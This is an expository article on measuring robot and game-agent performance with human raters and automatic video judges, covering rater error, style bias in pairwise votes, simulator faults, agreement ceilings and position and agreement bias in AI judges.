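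An accuracy of 90% is enough to rank agents correctly if raters make mistakes at the same rates for every agent. If they recognise 90% of successes and 90% of failures, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time will score 58%, and one that succeeds 50% of the time will score 50%. The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same. But suppose the weaker agent's failures often look like successes, so raters recognise only 60% of its failures. Its score then rises to 65%, and it ranks above the better agent.

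Individual marks are less reliable than the ranking, especially for strong agents. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and raters are 90% accurate, every 100 attempts will produce, on average, nine correct failure marks and nine wrong ones. The DeepMind team found something similar when it reviewed 100 attempts by human players that annotators had marked as failures. The player had failed in 59, the annotator had marked a success wrongly by mistake in 11, the annotator had been strict about what counted as success in 15, and the player's answer was ambiguous in 15.

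Some of the strict annotators marked players as failing for typing unnecessary text in the chat, or for including a potted plant that lay on its side in a row of objects. So even a plain success mark can include a judgement about how someone did the task.

### Newer tests against known outcomes

Few studies check people's votes on pairs of videos against known outcomes. The 97.6% from *Goodhart in the Planner* is one of the most direct results, but it comes from two labellers who were also authors and excludes pairs they couldn't decide.

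Human ratings and simulator scores can disagree when the task is to move in a certain way. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared people's ratings of task completion with the simulator's scores for 257 clips of 21 tasks, and found that agreement varied sharply between types of task. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, the simulator gave credit for staying upright and moving forward, but raters did not consider the movement walking or crawling. If the instruction was to walk, the raters' judgement is probably more valid.

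In other cases, raters may be considering something the task didn't ask for. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robot movements with each clip's true score shown on screen. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the lower-scoring clip because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy or indirect. Whether this counts as an error depends on whether the study is meant to measure elegance. A mismatch between votes and a program's score therefore doesn't prove that the raters were wrong, but it is a reason to watch the videos.

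### When scores are equal but votes are not

RoboArena's evaluators often gave two attempts the same progress score but still preferred one of them. Atreya and colleagues published some of the evaluators' written reasons, and these four show how varied they were.

| What both policies did | Why the evaluator preferred one |
|---|---|
| Picked up a cup instead of pushing it, then put it down | It returned to its starting pose, while the other kept grabbing the cup |
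| Took an object out of a bowl | It put the object on the table beside the bowl, which seemed more natural |
| Almost completed the task | It moved decisively, while the other got there by chance after several tries |
| Closed a drawer most of the way | It went straight to the drawer, while the other turned to some plastic food first |

One reading is that preferences capture quality that a success score misses. A policy that succeeds by chance will probably fail more often in later attempts, and a robot that keeps grabbing a cup may eventually knock it over. The person giving the instruction may also have wanted the object placed beside the bowl without saying so. Atreya and colleagues favour this reading and describe preferences as a rich source of information.

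On the other reading, preferences reflect style as well as whether the instruction was carried out. Neither policy pushed the cup, but the evaluator still chose a winner. Other evaluators preferred quick, confident movement, which isn't part of an instruction unless someone asks for it. Atreya and colleagues let evaluators decide what to base their preferences on, so a vote for speed was legitimate, but it isn't evidence that the faster policy followed instructions better.

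Each reading probably explains some of the votes. Researchers could estimate how many each explains by running each pair of policies again on the same task. If the policy that evaluators preferred after a tied score succeeds more often in the new attempts, the preference contained information about competence. If not, it was more likely a matter of taste.

Even a moderate preference for how one arm moves can make raters favor the less successful arm overall, without their ever choosing a failure over a success. Suppose a slow arm succeeds in 70% of its attempts and a quick arm in 60%, independently. Only the slow arm will succeed in 28% of video pairs, and only the quick arm in 18%. In the other 54%, both will succeed or both will fail. If raters always choose the successful arm when only one succeeds, and choose the quick arm in 70% of the other pairs because they like its movement, the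 quick arm will win 56% of all votes (18% plus 70% of 54%).

### Asking about success, harm and style separately

The simplest remedy is to ask raters separate questions. For each video, they can say whether the agent carried out the instruction and whether it damaged anything. They can then say which agent moved better, and finally which they prefer overall. In the 2022 BASALT contest, raters answered specific questions of this kind before giving their overall vote. In the example of the two arms, accurate answers about success would put the slow arm ahead by 70% to 60%, and the answers about movement would show why it lost the overall vote.

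Researchers can publish one ranking for success and another for preference. If they need a single ranking, they can rank agents by success rate and use preferences only to separate those with similar rates. They should decide in advance how to treat harm, since an arm that delivers the carrot but breaks the plate has followed the instruction but performed badly.

Raters may let style affect their success marks even when success has its own question. A rater who likes how the quick arm moves may mark its attempt successful when the carrot is only leaning on the rim. Researchers can check for this by comparing success marks with known outcomes, separately for smooth and clumsy attempts. If raters pass a larger share of the smooth failures than of the clumsy ones, style is influencing their success marks.

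### More camera views and recorded state

Asking raters extra questions doesn't help when the video doesn't show what happened. *Mixture of Horizons in Action Chunking* (2025) shows a simulated task in which the robot's arm completely blocks the view of the microwave it is supposed to open. A second camera would help there, and would probably have revealed the false grasp in 2017.

When the evidence is ambiguous, a judge may assume that the robot succeeded. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested AI models that judge whether a robot succeeded. They analysed one model's reasoning and found that it tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear, and that more reasoning didn't correct this. Human raters may do the same if the form has no "can't tell" option.

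Some outcomes are hard to see from any ordinary camera. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a part is fully in place, none of the 13 models that Navasardyan and colleagues tested exceeded 60% balanced accuracy. Cropping the video to the part of the scene that decided the outcome raised the best model's average accuracy by about two percentage points, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. Close-ups may help human raters as well, but showing the full scene beside them would be sensible.

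In simulation, researchers can often read the recorded state of the world, such as the exact position of the carrot and what it is touching, instead of relying on the camera. *SIMA 2* uses such data where it is available. Commercial games rarely provide it, so for some tasks the team's software reads the game's on-screen messages instead. On a physical robot, researchers would need extra sensors or someone to inspect the table.

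Recorded state can be wrong too. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that placed a can in a basket and let go. The physics software wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's wall, and threw it out at 22 metres per second. One policy failed 44 times on five tasks with thin-walled containers, and 40 of those failures included this kind of error. Not every error caused the failure, but 21 of the 40 attempts succeeded when the team replayed the same movements with the ejection slowed down.

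These errors also affected the ranking. The rank correlation between five policies' results in simulation and on a real robot was 0.40 with the original software and 0.97 after the team repaired the fault. People can spot the problem if they look for it. Five robotics engineers, asked whether clips were physically plausible, judged 37 of 40 clips of suspected ejections implausible. But the video doesn't show what launched the can, so raters who only have to say whether the robot succeeded could all record a failure, as the program did, and blame the policy for a fault in the simulator.

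*Mixture of Horizons in Action Chunking* shows the opposite error, in which the same simulator failed to register that a robot had clearly placed a shoe as instructed. Recorded state is therefore most useful as a second source of evidence. Researchers can compare it with the raters' success marks and examine every attempt where the two conflict. Raters shouldn't see the program's result before they answer, because their marks would then no longer be an independent check on it.

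### Measuring accuracy with hidden reference episodes

Reference episodes like DeepMind's can show how often raters are right, which alpha can't. To measure accuracy on the real material, researchers need to draw these episodes from it at random, including the difficult cases, rather than use the obvious test pairs that catch inattentive raters. They also need to determine the correct answers from evidence other than the raters' video, such as recorded state or a second camera. If experts had labelled the 2017 robot's attempts from the same camera angle, the same illusion could have fooled them and made the answer key wrong.

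The most useful references for paired votes are pairs in which one attempt is known to have succeeded and the other to have failed. The share of votes for the successful attempt directly measures how well votes track the instruction. Some of these pairs should resemble the carrot pair, and researchers should report the results for those separately, because a high overall average could hide a strong bias towards smooth movement.

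A small set of reference pairs gives only a rough estimate of rater accuracy. If raters are right on 90% of reference pairs, the 95% margin of error is about ±13 percentage points with 20 independent votes on separate pairs and ±6 points with 100. Estimating rater accuracy separately for each agent takes more pairs, but it is worth doing because a ranking can reverse when raters judge some agents more accurately than others. Researchers also need new reference episodes when they add an agent, because it may fail in ways that raters haven't seen.

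For some instructions, researchers cannot establish the outcome without human judgement. No sensor can measure whether a Minecraft house matches the style of its village. The best available reference is a careful verdict from several people who know the task well, have seen the house from every side and have had plenty of time to decide.

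## How should an automatic judge be tested against people who disagree?

Careful human verdicts are too expensive for thousands of video pairs, so many researchers use an automatic judge, usually a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that their judge for *MCU*, a large set of Minecraft tasks, labelled 30 samples nearly five times as fast as people, at about an eighth of the cost. Researchers usually test such a judge by comparing its verdicts with human votes, but those votes contain mistakes too, which limits what the test can show.

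### How a model compares two videos

The simplest method is to give the model the instruction and frames from both videos, labelled A and B, and ask which attempt is better. In *R2S-Eval*, the model first describes each video separately, covering how smooth and continuous the movement was, whether the task succeeded, and how well the robot controlled its force. It then receives only the two descriptions and must answer A or B. The researchers hide the policies' names and assign the letters at random.

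The second step can't recover anything the descriptions leave out. If the first step misses the carrot rolling onto the table, the quick arm will probably win. The prompt also tells the model not to assume any goal beyond what the robot visibly attempted. This discourages the model from inventing goals, but it might also let an arm that neatly moves the wrong object pass as successful. Three of the four criteria concern movement, so this judge is better suited to measuring overall quality than instruction following.

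In MCU, GPT-4o judges the two videos separately. It first writes criteria for the task, covering six aspects such as progress and efficiency. It then scores each video on a five-level scale, using one frame in every 30, and software compares the scores. The judge can miss a brief event that falls between two sampled frames.

Researchers usually test an automatic judge against human votes because the judge is meant to replace human raters, and because many instructions have no other agreed measure of success.

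### The ceiling set by human error

Suppose one video in every pair is better, and each rater independently picks it 80% of the time. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²). A perfect judge matches a single rater whenever that rater is right, which is 80% of the time. It matches the majority of three raters on 89.6% of pairs (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), because that is how often the majority is right.

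If the judge is right with probability *q* and the human verdict is right with probability *h*, they match with probability *qh* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *h*).

| Judge's accuracy | Matches one rater | Matches a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 89.6% |
| 90% | 74% | 81.7% |
| 80% | 68% | 73.8% |
| 70% | 62% | 65.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Comparing a judge's agreement with the majority to the agreement between two people is unfair, because majorities are more accurate than individuals and therefore easier for a good judge to match. When each rater is right 80% of the time, two raters agree on 68% of pairs, but a judge that matches the majority on 68% of pairs is right only about 73% of the time.

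Comparing the judge with individual raters removes this problem but leaves others. Suppose raters are always right on 60% of the pairs and guess on the rest because the camera hides the difference. Each rater is still right 80% of the time, and two raters now agree on 80% of pairs. A perfect judge would match a rater on 80% of pairs, but so would a judge that guessed on the hard ones. Collecting more votes from these raters would never distinguish the two judges.

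A judge can even score above the ceiling by making the same mistakes as the raters. If the judge and the raters all prefer a robot that moves smoothly to one that puts the carrot on the plate, each shared mistake counts as a match.

*PlaylistEval* avoids the ceiling because its pairs of written answers have an intended winner. In each pair, software has added more serious errors to the other answer. Majorities of three people chose the intended answer on 147 of 152 pairs (96.7%), and 93.0% of individual votes were for it. A judge that always chose the intended answer would therefore score 93.0% if tested only against individual votes, or 96.7% if tested only against majorities.

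The best AI judge chose the intended answer 75.4% of the time, but poorer judgement does not explain all of the gap between it and people. People received the relevant moments of video and could highlight the differences between the answers. The AI judges received 128 frames that software had retrieved from about 100 hours of video. In about 61 of the 100 errors that the researchers examined, the judge never received the decisive evidence. A fair test therefore gives people and the judge the same evidence.

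### What MCU's 91.5% measures

Zheng and colleagues had 20 expert Minecraft players compare pairs of videos of the same task, drawn from 500 recordings of agents and people. For each of the six aspects, players could choose A, B, "tie" or "both are bad". The researchers tested the judge only on the 236 pairs where players had chosen A or B. The 91.5% in the paper's summary is the average of six F1 scores. An F1 score combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.

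| Aspect | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 100 |
| Control of actions | 96 |
| Efficiency | 92 |
| Use of materials | 91 |
| Recognising errors | 86 |
| Task progress | 84 |

Task progress is the closest of the six to following the instruction, and it has the lowest score. Results also varied by task, from 62 for crafting to 100 for survival and exploration, with an average of 84. MiniCPM, a smaller open model, scored 80 on crafting, although its average was only 60. Researchers should therefore test a judge on the kind of task they plan to use it for.

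Leaving out ties and "both are bad" probably made the test easier, since it removed many of the closest pairs. With them gone, the judge also couldn't lose points for picking a winner where people saw none. In the Video2World study, ties and "both are bad" votes made up a third of the total.

The players also scored single videos. On task progress, the judge's scores correlated at 0.78 with the players' scores, which correlated at 0.83 with one another. If raters' errors are independent, even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.91 (the square root of 0.83) with a single player. Dividing 0.78 by 0.91 gives an estimated correlation of 0.86 between the judge's scores and the true quality of the videos, slightly worse than the 0.91 for one expert player. The judge used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and newer models may well do better.

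### R2S-Eval's judges against three raters

*R2S-Eval* tested eight open models as judges on 200 pairs from LIBERO and 200 from reconstructed scenes. On average, the judges matched the majority of three raters on 82.9% of the LIBERO pairs. The paper reports an average of 91.9% for the reconstructed scenes, but the eight individual results average 90.9%.

The judges matched the raters' majority on 82.9% of the LIBERO pairs, while any two of the raters agreed on about 86%. This comparison again favors the judges, because a majority is easier to match than a single rater, so the small gap understates how far they are from human performance. From the share of unanimous pairs, we can estimate how often a fourth rater would have matched the same majority, under two different assumptions about difficulty.

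| Match with the majority of three | LIBERO | Reconstructed scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight judges | 82.9% | 90.9% |
| Fourth rater, if all pairs are equally hard | 90.8% | 91.6% |
| Perfect judge, if all pairs are equally hard | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| Fourth rater or perfect judge, if raters are always right on some pairs and guess on the rest | 85.7% | 86.7% |

If all pairs are equally hard, the judges were about as good as a fourth rater on the reconstructed scenes but eight points worse on LIBERO. Under the other assumption, they were only three points short of perfect on LIBERO and scored above the supposed ceiling on the reconstructed scenes. They may have exceeded it by chance or because they shared some of the raters' tastes, or the raters may not have been merely guessing.

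Researchers who have the individual votes don't need these assumptions. They can calculate how often the judge matches each rater and compare that with how often the raters match one another on the same pairs. With five or more raters, they can also report the judge's results separately for unanimous and divided pairs. If each rater is right 80% of the time, a perfect judge would match nearly every 5–0 or 4–1 majority but only 80% of 3–2 majorities.

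The type of pair matters too. In each set, both robots succeeded in 66 pairs, both failed in 67, and only one succeeded in the other 67. *R2S-Eval* doesn't report the judges' agreement for each type, but on the 133 pairs with equal outcomes, the average judge must have matched the raters at least 74% of the time for LIBERO and 86% for the reconstructed scenes, even if it matched them on every pair with one success. Guessing would give 50%, so the judges detected differences that a success check would miss. The totals don't show whether they did this equally well when both robots succeeded and when both failed.

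### Why matching a ranking is weaker evidence

In RobotArena ∞, Jangir and colleagues compared rankings instead of individual verdicts. Their automatic judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, takes one video at a time and gives each frame a progress score from 0 to 100. It also receives simulator data, such as the objects' positions and what they are touching. An attempt's score is the average over the last 30% of its frames. Ranking the six policies by these scores gave the same order as the 8,749 human votes.

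An exact match between two rankings of six policies is unlikely to be luck, since there are 720 possible orders. But it doesn't show that a judge's individual verdicts are reliable, because the order depends on only 15 pairs and adding up many verdicts hides individual mistakes. A judge that picks the better of two policies only 55% of the time would be nearly useless for deciding which of two videos is better. Yet with 1,000 independent votes on each of the five pairs of neighbours in the ranking, it would get all five right more than 99% of the time.

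*R2S-Eval* shows that a judge can match human majorities more often than another judge does, yet rank policies less accurately by success rate. Of its eight judges, Qwen3-VL-32B matched the most human majorities on LIBERO (87.0%) and Gemma3-4B the fewest (78.0%). But Gemma3-4B's ranking of the policies was slightly closer to the order of their success rates (rank correlation of 0.829, against 0.813 for Qwen3-VL-32B).

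A judge that ranks policies in the same order as people do may also be unreliable in conditions where people didn't vote. The human ranking in RobotArena ∞ covers 70 scenes built from one collection of robot recordings. The arm that scored well because the target object happened to be in its path was working in scenes from another collection. The paper's appendix names this policy as Octo, although its main text gives RoboVLM the highest score in those scenes. The perfect match in the first collection didn't reveal this accidental success, but comparing human votes with the judge's verdicts on the videos of that arm might have.

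Comparing pairs can also make a small test look large. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) reports that its judge put 87.6% of 1,225 pairs of generated robot videos in the same order as people did. But all the pairs came from 50 videos. Each video appears in 49 pairs, so misjudging one can cause dozens of errors. The uncertainty is therefore closer to that of a test with 50 items than to that of a test with 1,225.

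### Checking for position preference

Automatic judges can favour the first or second option, just as people can favour the left-hand video. The standard check is to show each pair twice, once in each order. When *R2S-Eval* did this with the written descriptions, the judges chose the same video 91.5% of the time. They tended to favour option A when the two videos were nearly tied.

*PlaylistEval* ran the same check on judges of written answers. A judge that ignores position should pick the other letter every time the answers swap places.

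| Judge | Correct, original order | Correct, reversed order | Correct in both | Same letter both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 74.4% | 75.9% | 67.8% | 14.8% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 75.4% | 76.7% | 65.2% | 21.6% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 59.5% | 62.5% | 37.3% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 59.6% | 59.8% | 35.1% | 49.1% |

Gemma's accuracy hardly changed when the order was reversed, but it was right in both orders on only 35.1% of pairs. It chose the same letter both times on about half of the pairs. Random guessing would also do that, but it would choose A and B equally often, while Gemma chose A about 70% of the time in each order. The human raters chose A 49.8% of the time.

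Besides randomizing the order of the videos, researchers can have the judge compare every pair in both orders, if the budget allows, and record a tie when its choice changes with the order. They should also publish how often this happens, because overall accuracy can hide it.

### Checking for approval of failed attempts

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, found that models used as judges too readily approve flawed attempts, a tendency they call agreement bias. They tested models from more than 13 families on about 1,300 tasks, most of them on websites or in desktop software. The robot task was to hang a tool on a stand in simulation. They compared the models' verdicts with programmed checks, after fixing faults in the checks for the web tasks. Some judges recognised only half of the failures, and even a judge that recognised more than 90% of successes showed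 the bias.

An automatic judge's accuracy can depend on how many of the attempts in the sample succeed. A judge that recognises 90% of successes and 50% of failures will be right 82% of the time when four-fifths of the attempts succeed, but only 58% of the time when one-fifth do. Researchers should therefore report the two recognition rates separately, preferably for each agent.

*OSCAR* (2026) illustrates how a single accuracy figure can hide a judge's tendency to err in one direction. GPT-5 judged 100 real RoboArena clips, half of them labeled successes by humans, and matched the human labels on 78. The correlation between its verdicts and the labels was 0.58, which implies that 17 or 18 of its 22 errors were of the same kind, either passing failures or failing successes. Neither figure shows which kind was more common, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-5 was too lenient or too strict.

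Models can also make both kinds of error. *RoboReward* (2026) describes mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics. The model gave full marks to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it, but only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

A forced choice can hide agreement bias because the judge can't approve both attempts. For example, a two-step judge might wrongly describe the quick arm's dropped carrot as a success. It would then treat both arms as successful and choose the quick one for its smoother movement. Reference pairs like this one can reveal the bias.

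Taking a majority vote over several answers from the same model didn't remove the bias, and asking only for a verdict of success or failure made it worse. Andrade and colleagues got better results with a two-step prompt. The model first receives only the instruction and an opening image, and describes what a good attempt should look like. It then judges the actual attempt against that description. For the carrot task, it might write, before seeing either arm move, that the carrot must still be on the plate after the gripper lets go. The two-step prompt improved failure detection by up to 25 percentage points and overall accuracy by up to 14. The researchers think that models often have the information needed to recognize success but don't use it once they are shown a finished attempt.

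They tested the prompt on single attempts, so anyone who uses it to compare videos needs to check that it helps there too. That check needs new pairs of videos, because a prompt adjusted to match one set of votes may do worse on another. The bias also grew with the gap in capability between the agent and the judge, so a judge that passes with today's agents needs retesting with stronger ones.
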